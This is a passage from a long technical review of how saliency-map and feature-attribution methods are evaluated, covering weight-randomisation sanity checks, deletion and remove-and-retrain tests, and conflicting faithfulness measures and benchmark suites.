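| | Backed by rigorous research and testing | 10 |
| How did you check that the explanations were correct? | Compared them with expert knowledge | 15 |
| | Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 13 |
| | Used a quantitative measure | 12 |
| | Ran a user study | 4 |
| | Did not check, but they matched expectations | 5 |
| | Did not check, and unsure whether they were correct | 3 |
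| What difficulties did you have? | Did not know how to check the quality of explanations | 15 |
| | Did not know which method to choose | 8 |

Nine other respondents had used only inherently interpretable models, and six of them cited rigorous research as a reason. With groups this small, the difference is only suggestive.

If users choose software because it is easy to install, inventors gain few users by testing more. The users also had little reason to complain, since 26 of the 34 said explanations had helped them moderately or significantly, though Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied people may have been more willing to answer the survey. The survey documents how people choose methods now, long after the early papers, so it can't show what inventors expected in 2016. Any influence of users' preferences on those papers is conjecture.

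### Could explanation research have had its own ImageNet?

Researchers in image recognition also published many new methods with little theory behind them, but they could use a shared benchmark to see which ones worked. Zeiler and Fergus, for example, could check the error rate to confirm that their smaller filters were an improvement, but they had no such measure for the pictures that had given them the idea.

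Explanation research couldn't copy this arrangement directly, because the right explanation depends on the classifier. A benchmark for explanations would have to standardize the models and the question being answered, as well as the photographs. Moshkovitz and colleagues list creating a benchmark like ImageNet for explanations among the field's open problems. They don't recommend a universal benchmark for tests with people, because users and tasks differ too much.

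Smaller benchmarks were possible much earlier, since Olden and colleagues and Štrumbelj and Kononenko had tested methods on simulated data by 2010. If researchers had pooled such datasets, together with trained models whose behaviour they understood, they could have given every new method the same test. Failure on small models would have been informative, even though success would not have guaranteed success on large ones. More recent projects attempt something similar. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) mentions OpenXAI, a 2022 benchmark that covers properties such as faithfulness and robustness. MIB provides a fixed set of tasks and models for research on the internal parts of language models.

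A shared score can also lead researchers to improve the wrong thing. The closest thing to a common benchmark for saliency maps was the localisation test, which had ready-made boxes and published error rates. If every paper had reported it, researchers would have become better at drawing maps that cover the object, even when the classifier relied on the grass. A bad benchmark might have done more harm than none, because researchers would have mistaken steadily improving scores for progress.

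### In defence of the early papers

There are good reasons not to require a full user study in the first paper on a method. A trial of LIME with hospital doctors in 2016 would have shown that ten minutes per image was too long, and might have ended work on an idea whose main fault was slow software. A quick automatic measure suits that stage better because it lets researchers try many versions of a method and discard the worst.

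It is hard to know whether a measure used in place of a user study predicts anything useful. Moshkovitz and colleagues propose checking the measure once with people doing a specific task, then using it in later work on that task. Many papers could then rely on one user study. Few early research teams could have run such a study alone, but a group of laboratories could have.

Another defence is that methods often come before theory. Engineers built successful deep networks that theorists still can't fully explain, and researchers might likewise have learned what explanations are by building many of them. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that progress in deep networks could be measured by how well they predicted on common benchmarks, while explanation methods had no such measure. Their point about the missing measure is persuasive, but some theory did grow out of the early methods, including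 SHAP and later work on how the gradient methods are related. This theory clarified what the methods compute more than whether users should rely on them.

These defences justify the lack of user studies better than the lack of automatic tests, some of which needed only a small dataset and a readable model. They don't excuse claims that went beyond the evidence, such as Selvaraju and colleagues' conclusion that Grad-CAM was more faithful than all existing methods.

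## Did the maps depend on what the model had learned?

One test of saliency maps can be run automatically, without ground truth or human participants. A researcher scrambles a trained network's weights and checks whether its saliency maps change. If the map for a picture of a greyhound looks the same after the network has lost everything it learned about greyhounds, the map can't have shown what the network had learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran this test on the main gradient methods and reported that some failed. Other researchers have since disputed several of these findings, though not the idea behind the test.

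### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back toward the input until no trained weights remained. At each stage, they made new maps of the same pictures and compared them with the original maps. In a variant of the test, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in all the others.

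For photographs, they used Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, and scrambled the network in 17 stages. They also used small networks, with and without convolutional layers, trained on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing.

They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways:

- the rank correlation of the attributions with their signs;
- the rank correlation without the signs;
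- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows;
- the correlation between summaries of the edges in each map.

Keeping the signs can greatly change the correlation. Suppose four pixels have attributions of 4, −3, 2 and −1, and scrambling changes the first to −4. The correlation is 1 if the signs are dropped, because the two rankings are then identical, but −0.2 if they are kept.

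Maps from the plain gradient changed when the network's weights were randomized, and Adebayo and colleagues judged that Grad-CAM's did too. Maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, no matter how much of the network was randomized. For example, the guided backpropagation map for a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays was almost indistinguishable from the map for a network with entirely random weights.

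Gradient × input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. A bird was still recognisable in their maps after several stages of scrambling. The maps' correlation with the originals stayed high when signs were ignored, but with signs included it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Grad-CAM's result was less clear than the verdict suggests, because its maps stayed about as similar to the originals, as measured by SSIM, as those of guided backpropagation did.

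### Shuffling the labels

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. The networks memorised these labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training pictures but doing no better than chance on new ones. If an explanation stays the same whether the network was trained on true or shuffled labels, it can't reveal a real relationship between pictures and labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of a map of a CT scan that looks the same even when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses.

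The maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided backpropagation's maps changed visibly, but still gave positive relevance to most of the digit. In the maps from gradient × input and integrated gradients, many values changed sign but the digit's shape remained. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate one.

The digit's shape stays visible whatever the network has learned because the background of these images is black, and both gradient × input and integrated gradients with a black reference give black pixels a value of zero. Zero is arguably correct for the background, since a pixel that equals the reference has contributed no change. If so, the outline doesn't show that the map is unfaithful. But a reader would be wrong to take it as evidence that the network recognised the digit.

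### The edge detector

An edge detector is an old image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness, without using a classifier or any training. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps of the same photographs, and some of the maps looked strikingly similar to it. Those from guided backpropagation and its variants were the most similar. The edge detector also marked parts of the object that a person might expect a classifier to use, so its output would have passed the visual inspection that several of the original papers relied on.

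Even an untrained convolutional network can produce such a picture. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one small filter, followed by ReLUs whose outputs are added up. A one-dimensional version shows the effect. Let the filter compute

yᵢ = xᵢ₋₁ − 2xᵢ + 2xᵢ₊₁

along a row of pixels that are bright on the left and dark on the right. Away from the ends of the row, the gradient is:

| | | | | | | | | |
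|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Brightness** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Gradient** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the flat areas every ReLU is on, and every pixel has the same slope. At the last bright pixel, yᵢ is 5 − 10 + 2 = −3, so its ReLU is off and the slopes around it differ. The gradient therefore marks the edge, even though nobody trained the filter. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

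Passing the randomisation tests is only weak evidence for a method, because a method can pass them without explaining anything. For example, a program could use the network's weights to seed a random-number generator and print the resulting noise as a saliency map, which would change completely whenever the weights changed. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the tests necessary but not sufficient. Adebayo and colleagues proposed them as checks to run before using a method, and described their paper as a step towards more rigorous evaluation, not a verdict on existing methods.

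### Why guided backpropagation redraws the photograph

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain mathematically why guided backpropagation fails. They analyse a randomly weighted network with one convolutional layer, ReLUs and an output layer, and conclude that, with enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class the user asks about.

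A patch of two pixels with values (1, 0) shows how this happens. Suppose each filter has two random weights with a standard deviation of 1. Its ReLU is on if the first weight is positive. Among the filters that are on, the first weight averages about 0.8 and the second averages 0. Guided backpropagation adds up these filters with only positive multipliers, because it discards negative signals. The sum is roughly a multiple of (0.8, 0), which has the same pattern as the patch. The plain gradient has both positive and negative multipliers, so the filters tend to cancel and leave noise.

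The deconvnet also gives noise in this simple network, because it includes the filters that were off. In a network with max-pooling, however, a deconvnet that follows the pooling switches behaves much like guided backpropagation, because max-pooling mostly selects units that are on.

The recovery is not exact. In the two-pixel example, a dim patch comes back as strongly as a bright one. Leon Sixt found an error in the proof of the main theorem, according to the paper's acknowledgements, but the experiments don't depend on that proof and show the same effect. In VGG-16 with random weights, guided backpropagation and the deconvnet both reproduced the fine detail of a photograph of a cat. A small random network without convolutional layers produced only noise. The theory predicts this, because a filter that covers a whole photograph has far too many weights to average out.

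Nie and colleagues also tested whether the maps depended on the class. They compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The average difference was much larger for the plain gradient than for the other two methods, in both random and trained networks. They then altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the other two barely did.

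These results also show that guided backpropagation depends on training to some extent. In the trained VGG-16, its map left out much of the background because the trained convolutional layers respond only to certain patterns. Scrambling the layers above them made almost no difference to the map. The map therefore contains some information about which patterns get through the lower layers, but very little about how the network distinguishes a panda from a hat. Adebayo and colleagues' statement that some methods are independent of the model is too strong for guided backpropagation.

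### Adding a constant to every input

Kindermans and colleagues had proposed a different check in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017). Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues describe the principle behind it in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), which is that an explanation should respond to a change in the input only as the model does. The simplest version adds a constant to every input and adjusts the network to cancel it, so the predictions stay the same.

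Converting Celsius to kelvins is a change of this kind. Suppose a model predicts ice-cream sales as twice the temperature in Celsius, which gives 40 on a day of 20 °C. A second model takes the temperature in kelvins, a number about 273 higher, and computes 2 × 293 − 546 = 40. The gradient is 2 for both models, but gradient × input is 40 for the first and 586 for the second. Integrated gradients with a reference of 0 also gives 40 and 586. If the reference is converted too, from 0 to 273, integrated gradients gives 40 for both models.

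Guided backpropagation passes the shift test because the constant cancels before the first ReLU, so everything the method uses after that is unchanged. A method that passes the shift test may therefore fail the randomisation tests, and vice versa.

A changed attribution may not be an error here. The warm day raised predicted sales by 40 compared with 0 °C, and by 586 compared with absolute zero. The practical danger is that the reference can change without anyone noticing. If a program stores pixels on a scale from −1 to 1 rather than 0 to 1, an all-zero reference image is grey instead of black.

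### Does the verdict depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld objected in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that Adebayo and colleagues had chosen tasks on which even a good method might fail. A picture from the digit collection contains only a digit. If a trained network and a random one both respond to the digit, faithful maps of both will highlight it, and the maps will match even though the method is sensitive to the network.

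They proposed averaging the change in the map over several tasks:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(T = t | X = x).

Here S is the saliency map of picture x, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network. The last factor is the probability that the picture came from task t. A method fails only if the average change is zero.

They then designed tasks for which they knew what the map should highlight. In one, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the erasure. In another, a picture could contain a digit and a rectangle or circle, and they trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both networks were 99% accurate. For a task with photographs, they paired an object from one group of five categories with an object from another group, such as an espresso with a baboon. Only the object from the first group determined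 the label. The network was about 77% accurate.

In their examples, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that mattered, and the maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation can never reflect what a network has learned. But Yona and Greenfeld showed example maps without measuring how often the method succeeded, a weakness their work shares with many of the early papers. Their test is also easy to pass, because a change on one unusual task can be enough. Anyone debugging an ordinary ImageNet classifier still has reason to worry about the original result. Yona and Greenfeld recognise part of this problem and conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

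Padmanabhan and colleagues found that the result also varies with the network. They tested programs that locate objects in photographs, and scored by eye how much the maps changed for 15 pictures. Guided backpropagation scored 7 with EfficientDet-D0 but only 1 with Faster R-CNN. The high score does not count in favour of guided backpropagation, because EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so the method's special rule never applies and it computes the plain gradient.

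Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) reported in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* that integrated gradients did better on text than on images. For text, they used the language model BERT, trained to judge whether film reviews were positive. After they scrambled its weights, the similarity between old and new explanations was typically close to zero. With an image classifier, the similarity score SSIM remained fairly high, and fell by about half when they left out the multiplication by the input.

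They suggest that the difference arises because a language model represents each word as a long list of numbers. Integrated gradients gives each number an attribution, and the user adds these up to get one score per word, so positive and negative values cancel. This may be right, but the comparison also used different measures for text and images, and the measure for text takes account of signs. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues applied the rank correlation with signs to images, the correlation there also fell to about zero. Much of the apparent contrast between text and images may therefore come from the choice of measure.

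### Objections to the procedure

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, noticed that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly in the randomisation test, which scrambles a model's weights, but clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients in a deletion test. They argued that the randomisation test was at fault.

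One is that SSIM rewards noise. One factor in its formula is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a window, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero, and so is the whole factor. Adebayo and colleagues' own calibration had shown this. When they compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, the average similarity was within 0.002 of zero on all four measures. Gradient maps of deep networks are themselves noisy, so part of the plain gradient's good result may reflect noise and not sensitivity to the weights.

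Their other objection is that scrambling from the top leaves much of the network intact. The network is then g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower layers and g is the scrambled upper ones. If φ ignores a pixel, the output can't depend on that pixel whatever g does, so a faithful map must give it zero both before and after scrambling. Strong signals from φ also tend to stay influential. For example, a unit with random weights might receive two equally large groups of signals, with those in one group five times as strong. When the strong group raises the unit's output, the weak group has only about a 6% chance of raising it more.

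Scrambling a layer changes some networks even less. ResNets have skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. When Binder and colleagues scrambled single layers of a ResNet, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores. A faithful map should then stay similar too, so a method could do better on the test only by becoming less faithful.

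Binder and several of his co-authors had helped to invent LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome, but anyone can check their arguments. The arguments are strongest against partial scrambling, and explain less well why guided backpropagation's maps hardly change when every layer is random. Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does. They recommend using the test only to detect any change, and never to rank methods that pass.

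They also report a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, who found that the method passes if the test keeps the signs of the attributions. Adebayo and colleagues' own figures show the same result. The signed result is more relevant for this method because the signs show whether a pixel raised or lowered the score.

### Revised tests and current use

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the weight test in two ways. One was to average the maps over 50 noisy copies of each picture before comparing them, which removes some of noisy methods' advantage. For VGG-16, the gap in SSIM between the best and worst methods narrowed only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34.

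Their other version scrambles the whole network at once and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before.

The entropy is high when the attributions are spread over many different values. If it rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. Hedström and colleagues reason that a random network's predictions are less certain, so a faithful map of that network should have higher entropy.

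On this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. This is weak evidence in its favour, because a gradient map that is already noisy has little room to become more disordered, and a faithful map would not necessarily do so. In some settings, random attributions ranked above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or LRP, which should not happen in a sound ranking of explanations. Hedström and colleagues also scored the reliability of the tests on a scale from 0 to 1. Theirs usually scored higher than the original, but no test averaged above 0.74. They concluded that all ten methods they examined responded to scrambling to some extent and that none did well.

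The 2018 verdict on guided backpropagation therefore holds only in a narrower form. The method's maps depend somewhat on training, but they are a poor guide to why a network preferred one class to another. Nie and colleagues' experiments support this without relying on the disputed similarity measures. The case against integrated gradients is much weaker, since it rests largely on ignoring the signs of the attributions. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient passed the 2018 tests, but noise would have passed too. Sarpong and Commey list the deconvnet among the methods that failed Adebayo and colleagues' tests, but the 2018 paper did not test it, and the evidence against it comes from Nie and colleagues.

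Researchers still use the original procedure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) scrambles a new image classifier from the top down and reports the rank correlation without signs, despite objections to both choices. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) scrambles the last three layers of VGG-16, but cites Binder and colleagues' criticisms and treats the result as a complementary diagnostic.

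## Can an attribution be scored by removing the features it ranks highest?

A deletion test is meant to show which of two maps describes a model better. Randomisation tests can't show this, though they can reveal that a map doesn't depend on the model. If a map correctly identifies the parts of a photograph that raised the "greyhound" score, destroying those parts should lower the score quickly. The LRP researchers had tried this on handwritten digits by inverting pixels, so the test is often called pixel-flipping. Most of the same researchers soon extended it to colour photographs. The test needs no ground truth and gives each method a single number, but later work found several ways in which this number can be misleading.

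### The deletion test step by step

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, used this procedure:

1. Divide the photograph into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and rank them by their attributions, highest first.
2. Replace the pixels in the top square with random colours, run the classifier again and record the score.
3. Leave that square as it is, replace the next one, and continue until 100 squares are gone.
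4. Average the drop in the score over all the steps and all the photographs.

If x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the photograph after k replacements and L is the number of replacements, the result for one photograph is

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], with k running from 0 to L.

The letters stand for "area over the perturbation curve". A larger area means that the score fell sooner.

Suppose a model gives a photograph with four regions a greyhound score of 0.9. The dog's head contributes 0.4 of this, its legs 0.3, the grass 0.1 and the sky nothing. The remaining 0.1 is a constant. Map A ranks the regions head, legs, grass, sky. Map B ranks them grass, head, sky, legs.

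| Regions replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.54 |
| Map B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.38 |
| Average of all orders | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.40 |

All three curves start and end at the same scores, so only the order of removal affects the area. Map B does slightly worse than a random order, even though it ranks the most important region second. Because replaced regions stay replaced, the test can also detect redundant evidence that occlusion misses, such as a second greyhound.

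Samek and colleagues compared gradient maps, deconvnet maps and LRP maps on 5,040 photographs from each of three collections: ImageNet and the scene collections MIT Places and SUN397. They used existing classifiers unchanged and repeated the random replacements ten times. The 100 squares covered 15.7% of each picture. LRP had the largest area on all three collections. The deconvnet came second and clearly beat a random order, while the gradient came last and did worse than random on SUN397.

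All five researchers had helped to invent LRP. They argued that the test gives LRP no unfair advantage, because it doesn't use LRP's rule for dividing up the score. Their argument is reasonable, but the test puts the gradient at a disadvantage. A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and replacing a whole square with random colours is a large change. Samek and colleagues themselves wrote that the gradient addresses a slightly different problem.

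They also suggested that the gradient did poorly on SUN397 because the classifier had been trained on MIT Places, so its slopes might be unreliable for photographs from another collection. If so, the classifier may also be unreliable on the images used in the test, because a photograph covered in randomly coloured squares is much less like the training data than an ordinary photograph from SUN397.

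### Remove and retrain

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. A trained network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way was right 63.5% of the time. The remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed, so the first network must have failed largely because the pictures were unfamiliar.

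Their remedy, remove and retrain (ROAR), changes the training photographs as well:

1. Train a network and use it to make a saliency map of every photograph in the training and test sets.
2. In each photograph, replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on the altered training photographs.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test photographs.
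5. Train and test five networks in this way, then repeat the procedure for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

A good map should cause a large loss of accuracy, because the new network has to manage without the most useful pixels. Hooker and colleagues used ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes). They tested 18 versions of the methods, and also a version of the test that kept the top pixels and removed the rest, which meant training about 2,700 networks. With 90% of the pixels removed, the new networks had these accuracies:

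| Pixels ranked by | Birdsnap | Food 101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.7% | 84.5% | 76.7% |
| Random order | 38.1% | 68.4% | 63.5% |
| Edge detector | 44.3% | 69.6% | 65.9% |
| Gradient | 56.1% | 78.4% | 66.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 60.3% | 80.9% | 68.2% |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.8% | 75.7% | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 12.4% | 8.3% | 11.1% |
| VarGrad | 9.2% | 15.7% | 10.4% |

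Lower accuracy after the pixels are removed indicates a better map. The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than both a random order and an edge detector. VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of a photograph, did far better, as did SmoothGrad when it squared the gradients before averaging them. Ordinary SmoothGrad did very badly. After the 90% of pixels it ranked highest were removed from the Birdsnap photographs, accuracy was still 65.0%, almost as high as on the untouched photographs.

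The signs of the attributions probably explain much of this. If a ranking keeps the signs, the pixels with the most negative slopes come last, so they remain even when 90% of the picture is gone. These pixels affect the score strongly and may well lie on the object. Hooker and colleagues found that squaring the attributions, which removes the signs, put the three basic methods slightly ahead of a random order. It is therefore fairer to call these methods hardly better than random on this test than to call them worse.

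In Hooker and colleagues' results, guided backpropagation did slightly better than a random order on all three datasets when only 10% of the pixels were removed. On Birdsnap, for example, accuracy was 58.5% after removing the pixels it ranked highest and 60.1% after removing pixels at random. Hooker and colleagues nevertheless wrote that all three methods did worse than a random order at every level of removal. The result at 10% matters because people reading a saliency map look mainly at its brightest part.

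### A retrained network is a different network

ROAR measures the accuracy of a new network rather than the one the map explains. Suppose a bank's model uses income and ignores postcode, and the two are closely correlated. A faithful attribution ranks income first. If the analyst removes income and retrains, the new model can use postcode instead and be nearly as accurate, so ROAR would give the faithful attribution a poor score.

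Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the two networks differ and that redundant features can hide a loss. They expected accuracy to fall sharply once all the redundant features were gone, so they measured it at several levels of removal to catch the drop. This helps if the attribution ranks the redundant features together, but in the bank example it would rank postcode near the bottom because the model never used it.

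Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration on artificial data shows the same difficulty. They made examples with 16 features, only four of them related to the label, fitted a linear model, and removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 unrelated ones. Accuracy fell quickly when they did not retrain the model, but held until 75% of the features were gone when they did. They concluded that only ROAR, the test with retraining, had exposed the ranking as bad.

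However, all 16 features in their data share a source of noise. The best linear model generally subtracts this noise, partly by giving weight to the 12 unrelated features. Removing those features damages the model because it uses them, but a model retrained without them can subtract the noise using the other four. The deletion test therefore correctly identified what the fitted model relied on, which is what faithfulness concerns, while ROAR correctly identified which features the task required.

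ROAR also takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, with five levels of removal and three training runs each, but ruled out ImageNet because it would have required too much retraining. Grad-CAM was among the best methods in that comparison, and integrated gradients did poorly despite satisfying its axioms.

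### A bias towards blurry maps

Grad-CAM's maps consist of large smooth patches, and that alone may give them an advantage. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing pixels from photographs of birds without using any model. One removed scattered pixels at random, and the other removed a single random rectangle of the same total area. The retrained networks had these accuracies:

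| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| One rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

A network can often make up for a missing pixel by using its neighbours, but not for a missing head. ROAR therefore rates the random rectangle as a much better explanation than the scattered pixels, although neither contains any information about the model.

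Song and colleagues then blurred real saliency maps. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network. But it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, though many of the improvements were small. Another filter, which spreads each bright point over its neighbours, improved the score in 74. The results were similar for ROAD, a later variant of ROAR designed to reduce another distortion, in which the shape of the removed area reveals the class, as a dog-shaped hole would suggest a dog. On each dataset, the smoothness of the original maps accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods.

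Blurring a map can improve its ranking of the pixels. If a noisy map scatters high values over a dog's head, blurring may show that the head matters as a whole. The improvement from blurring is therefore weaker evidence against ROAR than the result for the random rectangle. Together, the two results cast doubt on the success of VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad, because Hooker and colleagues had noticed that those two methods removed whole objects while the others removed more scattered pixels. A comparison with randomly placed blocks would have shown how much of the two methods' gain came from the shape of the regions they removed.

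### Do the measures agree?

If several measures of faithfulness all captured the same property, they should rank explanations in roughly the same order. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, checked this with one network and the 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-10. They scored four attribution methods and an edge detector in three ways:

- They removed the most relevant pixels first, as Samek and colleagues had done, so that a fast fall in the score counted in a map's favour.
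- They removed the least relevant pixels first, so that a slow fall counted in its favour.
- They removed single pixels and calculated the correlation between each pixel's attribution and the resulting fall in the score.

They ran each test twice, replacing pixels with the average colour and then with random colours. When the most relevant pixels were replaced first, gradient × input ranked highest with the average colour and SHAP ranked highest with random colours. When the least relevant were replaced first, gradient × input ranked last. The edge detector was among the best even though it doesn't use the network, so the measure is a poor guide to faithfulness, at least in this setting.

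Part of the reversal again comes from the signs of the attributions. SHAP and gradient × input give negative values to pixels that count against the class, and the test treated those pixels as the least relevant. Removing them should raise the score, but the network was already more than 99% confident about 59% of the photographs, so the score could hardly rise. On the 1,600 photographs where its confidence was 80% or less, both methods beat a random order.

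Tomsett and colleagues also tested whether each measure ranked the methods in the same order from one photograph to the next. They used Krippendorff's α, which is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 if the order is always the same and about 0 if the order is random. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value here was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. When α is low, average scores are a poor guide to which method to trust for a particular photograph. A low α does not prove the measure faulty, because one method may really be better for one photograph and worse for another.

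For the same method and photographs, the correlation between the single-pixel measure and the first deletion test ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for the gradient. The two tests evidently measure different things. Tomsett and colleagues presented their results as proof only that such measures can be unreliable, and results from one small network could not support a stronger claim.

### Conflicting definitions of faithfulness

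Better measurement would not remove all of this disagreement. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that three established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders:

- Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when the selected features are removed. Higher is better.
- Sufficiency is the fall in the score when only the selected features are kept. Lower is better.
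- Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in the score that an attribution predicts and the actual change. Lower is better.

For example, suppose a bank's model gives 0.6 points for having a high income, a guarantor or both, and 0.4 for a clean repayment record. An applicant has all three and scores 1. One explanation gives her income as the reason, and another gives her repayment record.

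| Explanation | Score without this feature | Comprehensiveness | Score with only this feature | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Clean record | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The record does better on comprehensiveness, because the guarantor makes up for a missing income, but income does better on sufficiency, because it earns more points on its own than the record does. Both calculations are exact, so more data would not resolve the disagreement.

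The number of features removed at once can change which attribution has the lower infidelity. Occlusion gives income, guarantor and record the values 0, 0 and 0.4, while the Shapley values are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. If the test removes one feature at a time, infidelity is 0 for occlusion and 0.06 for the Shapley values. If it removes all three at once, infidelity is 0.36 for occlusion and 0 for the Shapley values.

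Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. Measuring it requires choosing which altered inputs to compare, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They want people to justify these choices by the setting in which the explanation is used. In the United States, for instance, lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. Shanklin and colleagues examined one bank's proposed procedure for selecting those reasons and found that the setting justified some of its choices but did not determine others.

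This convincingly explains why comprehensiveness and sufficiency differ, but it doesn't explain every disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues distinguish choices of this kind from errors in measurement. When an edge detector scores highly, a bad test is a better explanation than a different idea of faithfulness.

### What the shared suites standardised

Researchers have since collected the measures in shared software and benchmarks, so different groups can at least run the same calculation. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of automatic measures, lists the contents of several, including the software library Quantus and two benchmarks for feature attributions, OpenXAI and M4. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduced LATEC, a larger benchmark for images and three-dimensional data.

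| Suite | Measures | Properties covered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenXAI, 2022 | 11 | Faithfulness, stability |
| Quantus, 2023 | 27 | Faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity, randomisation, axioms |
| M4, 2023 | 6 | Faithfulness |
| LATEC, 2024 | 20 | Faithfulness, robustness, complexity |

LATEC fixes the most problems. It applies 17 methods to nine datasets, with three network designs for each. Klein and colleagues published all 326,790 saliency maps and 378,000 scores, so anyone with a new measure can test it on the same maps. They also report how much the measures disagree about each method, which an average score would hide.

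For image classifiers, they tested whether a method's rank varied less from one measure to another than random ranks would. It did in a large majority of cases for KernelSHAP, for a SHAP version of DeepLIFT, and for Expected Gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many reference inputs. It did in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, gradient × input, DeepLIFT and ScoreCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM. Random ranks would pass this test about 10% of the time, so the choice of measure could largely decide how those four methods ranked.

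Measures can also agree because they share a fault. LATEC's three measures of complexity agreed almost perfectly, and all gave Grad-CAM's maps higher complexity scores than most others, although Grad-CAM's maps look simpler to a person. Klein and colleagues suspect the scores were higher because all three measures treat each pixel separately, so a few scattered dots count as simpler than one smooth patch.

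The suites made the calculations repeatable but didn't settle which one to use. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 papers that had introduced more than 400 measures and variants, which they sorted into 41 groups. Eighteen of the groups directly concern faithfulness, called fidelity in their review. Guided removal of features, the family that includes the deletion test, appeared in 75 papers. Only tests against known answers were more common, appearing in 119. Retraining appeared in ten. Few measures came with a threshold for a good explanation, and the researchers found no generally accepted way to measure faithfulness. They did not run the measures, so their review doesn't show which ones work. They recommend using several and comparing the results with a random explanation.

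### Does any ranking of methods hold?

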